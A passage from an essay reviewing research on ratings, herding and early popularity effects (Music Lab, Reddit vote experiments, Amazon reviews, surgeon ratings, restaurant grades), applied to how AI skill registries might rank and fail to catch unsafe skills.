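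The trap also seems to account for most of the products that a market drops. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who pay to inspect firms before choosing one, and who see the results of earlier inspections. Buyers end up either judging a firm accurately or ignoring it permanently. In simulations with 15 firms and 5,000 buyers, most of the ignored firms were worth inspecting but had failed a run of early checks by bad luck. Cheaper inspection and more detailed feedback each saved many of them. When buyers checked five requirements before purchase, an average of 13.3 firms survived if later buyers could see which requirement had failed, compared with 6.7 if they saw only an overall pass or fail.

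*Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) studies firms that can each serve a limited number of customers at a fixed price. Apart from the few who choose at random, customers ignore every firm below a certain rating. Struggling firms therefore get reviews slowly, although they want quick feedback. Successful firms get reviews fast, although they have more to lose from a new one than to gain. If newcomers expect this treatment, some will never enter the market.

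In Vellodi's model, the best policy within a simple class of rating rules is a kind of tenure, in which the site stops counting a firm's reviews once its rating is high enough. Some bad firms then keep a good rating for as long as they exist, but the prospect of tenure attracts enough new firms that customers gain overall. If prices can adjust to ratings, it is best to count every review. Free skills have no price to adjust, which favours tenure, but each can serve any number of users, so having more suppliers would bring less benefit. Tenure would also be risky in a registry where publishers can update their code, since a skill could become malicious after its rating had stopped changing.

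### Exploration as a remedy

The direct way out of the trap is to get some people to try products that look worse. Individual users have little reason to volunteer, because they bear the risk and later users get most of the benefit. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) and *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) study a platform that withholds the full history from users and issues recommendations, some of which are undisclosed experiments.

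An example with made-up numbers shows why users would follow such recommendations. There are 100 pairs of products. In each pair, product A satisfies 60% of users, while product B has a 50% chance of satisfying everyone and a 50% chance of satisfying no one. Nobody who knew this would try an untested B. In ten pairs, however, a user happens to have tried B already, and in five of those it worked. The platform recommends B in those five pairs and in 20 of the 90 untested ones, where it will work in ten. A user who gets a recommendation for B therefore has a 60% chance (15 in 25) of being satisfied, which is no worse than with A. One trial in each of the 20 pairs shows which product is better there, and the platform can then recommend more experiments in other pairs.

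According to the abstract of a talk about the first of these papers on Microsoft's website, as the number of users grows, their average welfare approaches what the platform could achieve if it could order people to experiment. However, the method needs some stray trials to start, and it works only if users cannot see the history for themselves. A registry that publishes every install count would instead have to pay people to experiment or place a few random newcomers near the top of its lists.

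### How sellers and platforms bend the signal

In the models so far, a good rating has meant a good experience, but Johnen and Ng (2026) point out in *Harvesting Ratings* that it can also mean a low price. In their model, a newcomer of unknown quality competes with an established firm for one customer in each of two periods. The first customer leaves a positive rating if quality minus price exceeds the effort of rating. The second customer sees the rating but not the price the first paid.

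Suppose the established firm's product is worth 5 to customers, a good newcomer's is worth 10 and a bad newcomer's nothing. Competition pushes the established firm's price down to its cost, which the model sets at zero, so customers gain 5 by buying from it. A bad newcomer can match this by selling at 5 below cost. It takes a loss, may receive a positive rating, and then charges the next customer as if its product might be good. Johnen and Ng call this *ratings harvesting*. The bad newcomer can instead charge the same price as a good one, which earns money at once but disappoints the customer.

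When a good rating is valuable enough, bad newcomers do each of these some of the time. Good newcomers still earn positive ratings more often, so ratings are still somewhat informative. But if harvesting becomes too common, buyers won't buy from a newcomer even with a positive rating, and even good newcomers stay out of the market.

In Hui and colleagues' eBay simulations, buyers would learn faster if every buyer had to leave a rating, but the simulated sellers do not respond to the change. Johnen and Ng find that when ratings are easier to leave, sellers profit more from cutting prices to harvest them, so ratings become more numerous but less informative. They suggest showing the price each reviewer paid. Most skills are free, so their developers cannot harvest ratings by cutting prices, but the provider of a hosted agent could do so by offering generous introductory credits.

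Platforms may have their own reasons to tolerate inflated ratings. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, model a platform that labels sellers as good or bad and takes a commission on every sale. Good sellers deliver and bad ones do not, and sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more. If α is the share of good sellers with a good label and β is the share of bad sellers with one, the market survives as long as

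α(r − c) > β(1 − c)

where r is a good seller's gain from a sale, 1 is a bad seller's gain, and c is the commission.

Suppose that r = 0.85 and c = 0.72, their illustrative values, and that the platform labels 90% of good sellers correctly. If it raises the share of bad sellers with a good label from 10% to 40%, the proportion of sellers who are good falls from 91% to 88%, but the proportion of visits that end in a sale rises from 91.5% to 91.9%. If the share goes above about 42%, trust collapses and revenue drops to zero. Inflating the labels gains the platform very little in this example, but accurate labels cost money, so it has little reason to pay for them. The result can reverse if the platform sets its own commission, because high fees drive out good sellers unless the labels are accurate.

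Customers notice when a bad seller fails to deliver, which limits inflation here. A platform that gave good labels to skills that secretly copied files would not face that limit until somebody exposed the theft.

### Why a hidden safety property escapes

Suppose a skill harms its user in 1 task out of 1,000, and users notice 5% of these cases. Users would then notice harm in only 1 task in 20,000. If each rating reflects one task, 200 ratings would contain an average of 0.01 reports of harm, and there is a 99% chance that they would contain none. If users instead completed 100 tasks before rating, the same number of ratings would contain an average of one report. Asking for ratings after long use would therefore help.

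A report that does arrive barely changes the average. Adding one 1-star rating to 10,000 ratings that average 4.8 lowers the average by less than 0.0004. Even if all the other ratings were four or five stars, chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.004, about ten times as much.

More ratings help buyers learn whether a skill is safe only very slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when learning succeeds, buyers' remaining doubt shrinks exponentially as reviews accumulate, at a rate that depends on how differently people review good and bad products. In the newcomer example above, about eight ratings typically multiply the odds that a good newcomer is good by 20. For a harmless skill, each rating without a report of harm multiplies the odds that it is harmless, rather than faulty in the way just described, by only 1.00005, so it takes about 60,000 such ratings to reach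 the same factor of 20. If users never notice the harm, safe and unsafe skills get identical reviews, and buyers can't tell them apart however many reviews they read.

Exploration doesn't solve this problem. It sends more people to untested listings, but they rate how well the skill does its task, such as tidying spreadsheets. To learn about a hidden safety property, the platform would have to test the code directly.

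A written report can do much more than its star rating. If one user finds the stolen files on a stranger's server and explains how they got there, a moderator can remove the skill the same day. This requires a reporting channel in which one credible complaint outweighs thousands of satisfied users, and someone to separate it from mistaken complaints, which could easily be more common than one in 20,000.

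### Perfect ratings and the order of safety

If ratings work perfectly and a registry lists its skills in exact order of usefulness, the safety of the top skills depends on how usefulness and safety are related. If the two follow a bivariate normal distribution (a joint bell curve) with correlation r, the chance that the more useful of two random skills is also the safer one is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

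| Correlation | How it could arise | Chance that the higher-ranked of two skills is safer | Average safety of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | Careful developers write code that both works better and leaks less | 67% | 0.88 standard deviations above the mean |
| 0 | The danger lies in a shared component that useful and useless skills are equally likely to contain | 50% | At the mean |
| −0.5 | Wide access to email and files makes a skill more useful and gives an attacker more to steal | 33% | 0.88 standard deviations below the mean |

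All three cases are plausible, and a registry could contain a mixture of them. The ratings would look the same in each, so only outside measurements, such as security audits, can show which applies.

Better ratings do not always improve safety either. Suppose a ranking has a correlation of only 0.6 with usefulness, and its errors are unrelated to safety. In the positive case, where more useful skills tend to be safer, the higher-ranked of two skills is the safer one 60% of the time, and perfect ratings would raise this to 67%. In the negative case, it is the safer one 40% of the time, and perfect ratings would lower this to 33%, because users would get better at finding useful skills, which in this case tend to be more dangerous.

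## Controlled experiments on early popularity and early ratings

In the models above, whether an early lead lasts depends on how strongly people respond to it and whether anyone still tries the product that is behind. Experimenters can measure both by running several copies of the same market or by giving early success to randomly chosen products.

### Music Lab

The best-known experiment with parallel markets is Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 participants, mostly young people in the United States, and randomly assigned each one to one of nine "worlds". Participants in eight worlds saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, while those in the ninth,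 the independent world, saw no counts. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent world to measure its quality, since participants there could not copy each other.

Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and the participants in each world were alike on average. Large differences in a song's success between worlds therefore had to come from chance events that social influence had amplified. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each participant. In the second, participants who could see download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The figures in the table come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009).

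| | Experiment 1: unsorted grid | Experiment 2: ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of listening to the current top song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality without counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality in the eight worlds with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Inequality here means the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. Visible download counts made success more unequal in both experiments, and the effect was much larger with the ranked list than with the grid. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

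They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Showing the counts raised unpredictability in both experiments. It was about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

Besides sorting the songs, the second experiment changed the layout from a grid to a column, and 74% of its participants were female, compared with 36% in the first. These differences probably do not explain the rise in inequality, because inequality fell slightly in the independent world, which had the same new layout and the same kind of recruits. Sorting had little effect on which songs did well on average, since the correlation between songs' average ranks in the two experiments was 0.93. It did change how far ahead the most popular songs were, and probably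 how much their success varied from world to world.

#### How much quality mattered

Salganik and colleagues write that the best songs "rarely did poorly" and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible. Watts reported in a 2007 *New York Times* article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, that a song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. The song "Lockdown" was 26th in quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another.

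Salganik and Watts found that, in the ranked-list worlds, knowing the quality of every song reduced the error in predicting market shares by only 16% compared with guessing that all 48 songs would get equal shares.

Salganik and Watts also repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality was similar, but unpredictability appeared to be lower. These participants listened to about seven songs each instead of three or four, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this kept good songs from going unnoticed. That fits the models in which a market needs people to keep trying unpopular products, though the repeat had only two worlds with download counts.

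Success with one audience was almost no help in predicting success with the other. When Salganik and Watts used one group's final market shares to predict the other's, the error fell by 2% in one direction and rose by 3% in the other. A skill registry whose first users are mostly programmers could have a similar problem when a wider public arrives and sees rankings based on the programmers' choices.

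### Reversing the chart

If popularity feeds on itself, songs that falsely appear popular should become popular. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they reversed the rankings in two worlds. The most downloaded song swapped its list position and download count with the least downloaded song, the second most downloaded with the second least, and so on. From then on, the site added real downloads to the false counts.

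For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Reversing the chart also weakened the link between popularity and quality and reduced total downloads, so it harmed listeners as well as the demoted bands.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) and came to a more optimistic conclusion. He found that the reversal put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs that had swapped places, and that the better song then gained ground in all 20. In most of these pairs, participants downloaded the better song more often after the reversal, despite the false counts.

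The two analyses are compatible, because a poor song could gain a lot from its false rank while still losing ground to a better one. The reanalysis is less reassuring about how quickly rankings recover, since the correction was unfinished when the experiment ended. Among the second half of the participants, the song that had fallen from first place to last beat the song that had replaced it at the top by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other.

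### Whether markets correct themselves

Van de Rijt also looked for self-correction in the original Music Lab data, where nobody had falsified the counts. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world. Between the earlier and later halves, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 with the grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 with the ranked list. Because samples of this size are noisy, even participants who saw no counts would have reached only about 0.79 with the grid and 0.75 with the list in the later halves.

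Later choices in the grid worlds were therefore almost as close to quality as they could be. Those in the ranked-list worlds were not yet as close, and in one of the eight they had moved further from quality. In that world, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in the other seven. Van de Rijt acknowledges that this case conflicts with the claim of self-correction, though it could be noise.

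Salganik and Watts did not expect a longer run of the same experiments to give very different results, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end. They disagree with van de Rijt partly because their figures use all downloads since the start, which change slowly, while van de Rijt's use only the downloads in each half.

Van de Rijt ran a longer experiment to see where such a process ends. It had seven choices between two options, including election candidates, wallpapers, song fragments and a visual puzzle. Each choice ran once with 530 participants and once with 3,500. Van de Rijt counted as "better" the option that more people chose without seeing anybody else's choice. Van de Rijt made the worse option look popular at the start, but the better option ended up ahead in every run.

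This happens because people often respond to a majority, but too weakly to sustain it. In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another line. When everyone before them gave the same wrong answer, 37% of participants' answers were wrong too. When one person disagreed with the majority, the figure fell to 9%. People answering in turn would soon return to the right answer, because each honest answer makes the next one easier.

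However, van de Rijt restricts the argument to settings where unpopular options are as easy to find as popular ones. This condition held for a choice between two wallpapers and roughly held for 48 songs on one page, but it does not hold for Hugging Face, which has nearly three million models. Salganik and colleagues expected that a longer list of songs would have made success more unequal and less predictable. The evidence for self-correction therefore comes mostly from markets much smaller than those for AI models and agents.

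### A single early vote

Music Lab participants copied each other's downloads. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether people also copy each other's ratings, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013. An unnamed news site similar to Reddit randomly gave some new comments a false upvote and others a false downvote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 95,290 comments received no false vote, which leaves about 6,000 that did. UPI (2013) reported that readers cast 308,515 votes, which is about three per comment.

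A false upvote made the first person to rate a comment 32% more likely to upvote it too. It also raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social influence bias*. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them. The size of the effect depended on the topic.

These results weaken one of the main arguments for ratings, Acemoglu and colleagues' case that reviews escape herding, because it assumes that the existing score does not influence reviewers. The score did influence them on the news site, and Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that seeing earlier ratings "creates path dependence in ratings". Arena's blind votes avoid this problem, but it remains in any store that shows the average score beside the rating button.

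*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit with partly different results. A false upvote raised the final ratings of posts by 11% on average but did not raise those of comments. A false downvote lowered the ratings of posts by 5% and those of comments by 37%, so Reddit's readers, unlike those of the first site, did not correct false downvotes. This may be because low-rated comments sink down the page, where fewer people see them and can vote them back up.

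A false upvote also made a post 25% more likely to reach a rating of 2,000 or more, and a false downvote made a comment 47% less likely to do so. A single vote barely changes a total of 2,000, so the effect must come from its influence on readers or on the item's early position.

In both experiments, a single early vote affected the final score, but the results differ on whether good or bad votes matter more. If a competitor gave every new skill a bad first rating, a marketplace could not assume that its users would correct the scores. The experiments also provide little evidence about how long an effect lasts, because comments and posts attract attention for a short time, while a skill that competes for a year has much longer to recover.

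### Early success on four platforms

Van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang and two co-authors tested other kinds of early success in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). They gave money, ratings, awards or signatures to randomly chosen recipients on four real websites and compared them with a similar group that got nothing. Most of the figures below appear in Healy's *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014) and exclude the researchers' own gifts.

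| Website | Sample | Early success | Later success without it | Later success with it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding) | 200 new projects | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations | 24 days |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings | 14 days |
| Wikipedia (encyclopedia) | 521 top editors | An award | Fewer awards | More awards | One month |
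| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures | Two weeks |

The length of the Kickstarter study comes from a summary by the board-game publisher Stonemaier Games. Because the recipients were chosen at random, differences in merit cannot plausibly explain the results as a whole. Of the Kickstarter projects that received a gift, 70% attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of those that did not. The petition result was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.079).

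Additional gifts helped much less than the first. In a second Kickstarter test, 32% of projects attracted a donor without a gift, 74% after one gift and 87% after four gifts from separate donors. The difference between one gift and four was not statistically significant. According to van de Rijt's later reanalysis, projects with four gifts received 1.91 times as many further donations as those with one. This corresponds to a feedback strength of about 0.5 in the urn formula, low enough for an early lead to fade in the long run. On Epinions, reviews with four early ratings did no better than reviews with one.

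The early donations increased the number of later donors. But Van de Rijt notes that projects with these gifts were no more likely to reach their funding goal, the outcome that project owners cared about most.

#### A visible number without a better position

van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the petition experiment with a design that could detect smaller effects. They posted 400 petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start. The real signatures came mostly from people who signed many of the petitions, including one person who signed 321. Without these repeat signers, the average petition attracted 0.47 signatures if it started with 5, and 0.81 if it started with 59.

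The effect is real but tiny, since it took about 150 starting signatures to attract one more. At that rate, 4,000 false signatures would attract about 25 real ones. The petitions never had enough signatures to appear on the site's "Popular" list, so readers could respond only to the number itself. O'Reilly's 4,000 false downloads, by contrast, moved a skill to the top of a chart.

In Music Lab, too, counts had a larger effect in a sorted list than in a random grid. Both comparisons are imperfect, because signing a petition differs from choosing a tool and Music Lab changed its layout along with its sorting. Still, they suggest that a marketplace could reduce the effect of early luck more by changing how it sorts listings than by hiding the counts and keeping the same order.

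#### First reviews for new workers

An early review can also help because it contains useful information. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them either detailed or brief public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further.

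These evaluations described real work, unlike a false upvote, so some of the later success may reflect employers learning whom to hire rather than following a crowd. Workers who were not selected had no comparable way to show their ability, even if they were just as good. A paid trial with a published evaluation could show a new AI agent's ability in the same way, and it would give buyers more information than a batch of free likes.

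### When a worse option can stay ahead

In some experiments, the worse option does end up ahead. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) explains why this happens in some cases and not others. Some people seem to consider only which option is ahead, not by how much, so an option's chance of being chosen jumps as soon as it becomes even slightly more popular than another.

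Suppose that 45% of people would choose A and 55% would choose B if both were equally popular, a gap of 10 percentage points. If moving from just behind to just ahead raises A's chance by 14 points, A attracts 38% of people when it is just behind and 52% when it is just ahead. A can then keep a small lead even though B is more appealing. If the jump is only 6 points, A attracts 48% when it is just ahead, which is too few to keep its lead.

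Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the less appealing option can stay ahead permanently whenever the jump is larger than the gap in appeal. In theory, this can also happen with a smaller jump, because people may respond more strongly to large majorities. In data from three experiments, covering a total of 57 choices about politics, facts and taste, the less appealing option could stay ahead permanently whenever the jump exceeded the gap, and rarely otherwise.

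In one of the three experiments, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) asked factual questions and ran each one at least 30 times with separate groups. Groups often locked in on the wrong answer to some questions but never did on others. Self-correction is therefore common but not guaranteed, even when both options are visible.

The jump in traffic when a skill reaches first place in a ranked list works the same way. If the theory is right, sorting mostly endangers good products whose advantage is small. This is consistent with the finding that the best songs usually recovered from a bad start. To apply the theory, a registry could randomly swap two adjacent listings for some users, measure how many installs the higher position adds, and compare that with the difference in appeal when both get equal exposure.

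### Quality that participants could judge

In all the tests of self-correction described here, "quality" means what people choose or prefer when they do not see what others chose. Salganik and Watts therefore call it "appeal", and van de Rijt says that the better option need not be better in any objective sense. When a market corrects itself in these experiments, it moves towards what users like, which favours safety only if users can recognise safety and care about it.

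Van de Rijt also reanalysed a 2009 wine tasting in which participants rated three wines after seeing false ratings from four earlier tasters. Two of the wines were identical, but 66% of participants preferred the one with the higher false ratings (counting ties as half). The third was the same wine with vinegar added, a difference people could notice. The false ratings placed it above one of the clean wines, but only 17% of participants agreed.

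People trusted their own taste when they could detect a fault, but the earlier ratings swayed many of them when they could not detect any difference. A skill that secretly copies its users' files is closer to the second case.

The result on marginal majorities implies that if an honest skill and a malicious one appear equally good, any jump is enough for either one to stay ahead, because the gap in appeal is zero. Which one stays ahead then depends on chance. If the malicious skill is slightly more convenient, for example because it asks for permission less often, the gap in appeal favours it. Self-correction would then help the malicious skill recover from a slow start and overtake the honest one.

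None of the experiments described here used AI products or showed participants a safety label. Music Lab's design could be adapted to do both. Researchers could fill several copies of a skill registry with the same tools, plant a harmless imitation of data theft in some of them, and show audit results in half of the copies. The copies without audit results would show how often early luck puts a dangerous tool at the top of the ranking, and comparing them with the other copies would show how much the audit results change that.

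## What the records of ordinary marketplaces show

Most of the experiments above lasted weeks or months, and few participants had money at stake. Records from shopping sites cover years of real purchases. But nobody assigned the early ratings in these records at random, so researchers need another way to separate the effect of bad early ratings from the effect of a bad product.

### The same vacuum cleaner on two websites

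As a doctoral student, Sungsik Park wondered why a product might have 100 reviews and 4.7 stars on Amazon but only four or five reviews and two stars on another retailer's site. According to the University of Florida's *Shopping online?*, such differences prompted *The Fateful First Consumer Review* (Park, Shin and Xie, 2021).

Park and colleagues' main sample was all 177 vacuum cleaner models that had at least one review on both Amazon and Best Buy on 6 January 2015. For more than 30% of these, the first review was positive on one site and negative on the other. The researchers then compared each model's later reviews on the two sites.

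The same vacuum cleaner has the same suction, noise and reliability on both sites, so if it does worse on the site where its first reviewer was unhappy, its quality cannot be the reason.

Park gives the main results in an interview in *Faculty research*, published by his business school, the Darla Moore School of Business. A year after the first review, products whose first review was negative had an average rating 0.29 stars lower than products whose first review was positive. This gap shrank over time, but the gap in the number of reviews grew. Products with a positive first review had 15 more reviews after six months and 36 more after a year. Both gaps remained after three years. The researchers found the same pattern for toasters and digital cameras, and when they compared Amazon's American and Canadian sites.

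Some of the gap in ratings may be arithmetic. If the average includes the first review, changing that review from five stars to one lowers the average of 14 reviews by 0.29, even if the other 13 are the same. This cannot explain the gap in the number of reviews. Park and colleagues' explanation is that a bad first review puts off some of the buyers who would have corrected it, which is a milder version of the trap in the bandit models.

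A difference of 0.29 stars can matter a good deal in a ranked list. If products' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, a product that loses 0.29 stars moves from the middle of the list to the bottom quarter.

The comparison does not remove differences between the two retailers. One might pack a model badly or describe it misleadingly, which would annoy both the first buyer and later ones. Park and colleagues recorded the price on each site, but packing and descriptions are harder to measure. They also had no sales figures, so they inferred from the number of reviews that sales had suffered. Products with no reviews on one of the sites could not enter the sample, so the study may miss the worst failures.

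Despite these gaps, the study is good evidence that early ratings have lasting effects, especially because its results match those of the experiments that assigned first votes at random. Three years is also longer than most AI models stay competitive. The study is weaker evidence on whether early luck overrides quality, because Park and colleagues compared each product only with itself, not with better or worse competitors.

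### A first complaint on eBay

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reconstructed the histories of eBay sellers and found that weekly sales grew by about 5% before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by about 8% after it. If those rates were weekly and lasted for ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would have about 163 with growth or 43 with decline. Later negative ratings arrived faster but did much less damage, and sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the site.

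The first complaint may not have caused the whole decline. Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left, which suggests that some had stopped trying. A seller who is winding down would have both falling sales and unhappy customers. A first negative rating isn't always early, since it can come after hundreds of sales. A sharp drop also doesn't show that a mistaken impression lasts. Hui and colleagues estimate that buyers can classify an eBay seller after 25 transactions, which suggests that such an impression usually wouldn't last if the seller stayed in business that long.

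### Stars and laboratory tests

An early lead based on ratings would endanger users less if ratings reflected safety. In *Navigating by the Stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products. The Fiscal Times puts the number of user ratings at 344,157. The categories included car seats, bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors, whose main purpose is safety or health.

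*Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2016) reports that, of two products, the one with the higher user rating also had the higher test score only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the bell-curve formula used above for usefulness and safety, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

Smoke alarms show why the link between user ratings and safety might be weak. Owners can judge how easy an alarm is to install and how often cooking sets it off, but few ever find out whether it would wake them in a fire. An alarm that isn't sensitive enough might even get better reviews, because it gives fewer false alarms.

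De Langhe and his co-authors also found that many averages were based on too few ratings to be informative, and that shoppers relied on the average whether it came from few ratings or many. When two products had the same test score, people tended to give more stars to the one that was more expensive or had a premium brand.

*Imperfect Progress*, a commentary by Itamar Simonson, defends user reviews as a form of word of mouth that often greatly improves people's estimates of quality, and points out that only a small minority of consumers use Consumer Reports. De Langhe and his co-authors found that Amazon ratings were also a poor predictor of prices for used products. Those prices reflect what buyers themselves value, and a buyer may reasonably care more about a quiet vacuum cleaner than a powerful one. Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, replicated the weak link between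 ratings and test scores.

This objection is weaker for safety, because how well a helmet protects someone's head is not a matter of taste. A more serious limitation is that Consumer Reports' overall scores combine safety with convenience and other features. The 57% figure therefore describes tested quality in general, and the figure for safety alone could be higher or lower.

### Surgeons

Death rates after heart surgery are a more direct measure of safety. Five American states publish the death rate among each surgeon's patients within 30 days of coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, looked up all 614 surgeons whose rates were published and found online ratings for 590.

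The correlation between surgeons' ratings and their patients' death rates was −0.06, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Ratings averaged 4.4 stars both for the quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates (up to 0.41%) and for the quarter with the highest (2.34% or more). Okike and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no correlation between doctors' ratings and malpractice claims, or between surgeons' ratings and the number of operations they performed.

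The true link between surgeons' skill and their ratings may be stronger than the measured correlation of −0.06, because both ratings and death rates are noisy. The median surgeon had only four reviews. If every surgeon performed 100 operations and every patient had the average 1.68% risk of death, about 18% of surgeons would have no deaths and 24% would have three or more. A stronger true link wouldn't help patients much, though, since they have to choose using the same few reviews.

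A much larger study, *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018), compared patients' ratings with other doctors' opinions. It covered 223,715 reviews of 41,104 physicians in ten large American cities. The ratings of the 1,142 physicians whom their peers had chosen as "America's Top Doctors" did not differ from those of the rest overall, although they did in four specialties. However, peer reputation is a less direct measure of safety than death rates.

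#### A case where ratings did reveal danger

Susan Lu and Huaxia Rui found a different result in Florida. Their paper, *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?* (2018), matches ratings on the site RateMDs with hospital records of bypass operations in 2013. At first, surgeons with higher ratings seemed to have higher death rates, Purdue University reports.

A better surgeon can have a higher death rate if the sickest patients go to the best surgeons. Suppose a highly rated surgeon loses 1% of routine patients and 5% of severely ill ones, while a low-rated surgeon loses 2% and 8%. If 60% of the first surgeon's patients are severely ill but only 10% of the second's are, the first has an overall death rate of 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for the second.

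Lu and Rui therefore concentrated on patients who arrived through the emergency department, who have less choice of surgeon, and adjusted for the remaining differences in health. The result then reversed, and surgeons with fewer than four stars had significantly higher death rates in hospital than surgeons with four or more stars or no ratings.

This may be consistent with Okike and colleagues' findings. Only 107 of their surgeons had fewer than four stars, so their correlation mostly reflects differences between good and very good ratings. Ratings could identify some of the worst surgeons even if they don't rank the others correctly. Okike and colleagues also compared death rates across rating groups and found no significant differences, but their lowest group contained only 13 surgeons.

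Lu and Rui suggest that ratings were informative because patients and their families can observe the outcome of heart surgery fairly easily. This fits the distinction between experience and credence attributes. A family knows if a patient has died, even if it cannot tell whether the surgeon was at fault.

### Restaurants before and after hygiene cards

Restaurant hygiene is harder for customers to observe. Food poisoning often begins a day or more after the meal, and the victim may have eaten elsewhere in the meantime.

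Reviews may still contain clues about hygiene. In *Where Not to Eat?* (2013), Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues trained a program on the text of Yelp reviews that could distinguish Seattle restaurants with severe hygiene violations from those with none more than 82% of the time. However, Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho showed in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019) that this test used only 612 inspections with very good or very bad results, out of about 13,000. When they used all the inspections, the reviews did not significantly improve predictions based on a restaurant's inspection history and other known information.

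In November 1997, a local television station in Los Angeles broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to have restaurants display the grade from their hygiene inspection on a card in the window. Each city in the county could decide whether to require the cards, and most required them by the end of 1998.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. What customers learned from eating there or from their friends had not led them to choose cleaner restaurants. After the cards were introduced, restaurants with an A brought in 5% more revenue than those with a B. Jin and Leslie also found that the cards raised inspection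 scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

#### The disputed fall in illness

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that people had cited the 20% figure in 61% of the public debates they identified about introducing restaurant grades. But when they extended the data, the effect disappeared.

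Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit southern California shortly before that period. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. After the outbreak, illness fell throughout the region, including in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues give the following rates of reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

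| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had also introduced cards in 1998. They found a similar "effect" there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. When they used these counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, they found no effect in Los Angeles. They also attribute a later estimate by Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005), a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions, to the same problems.

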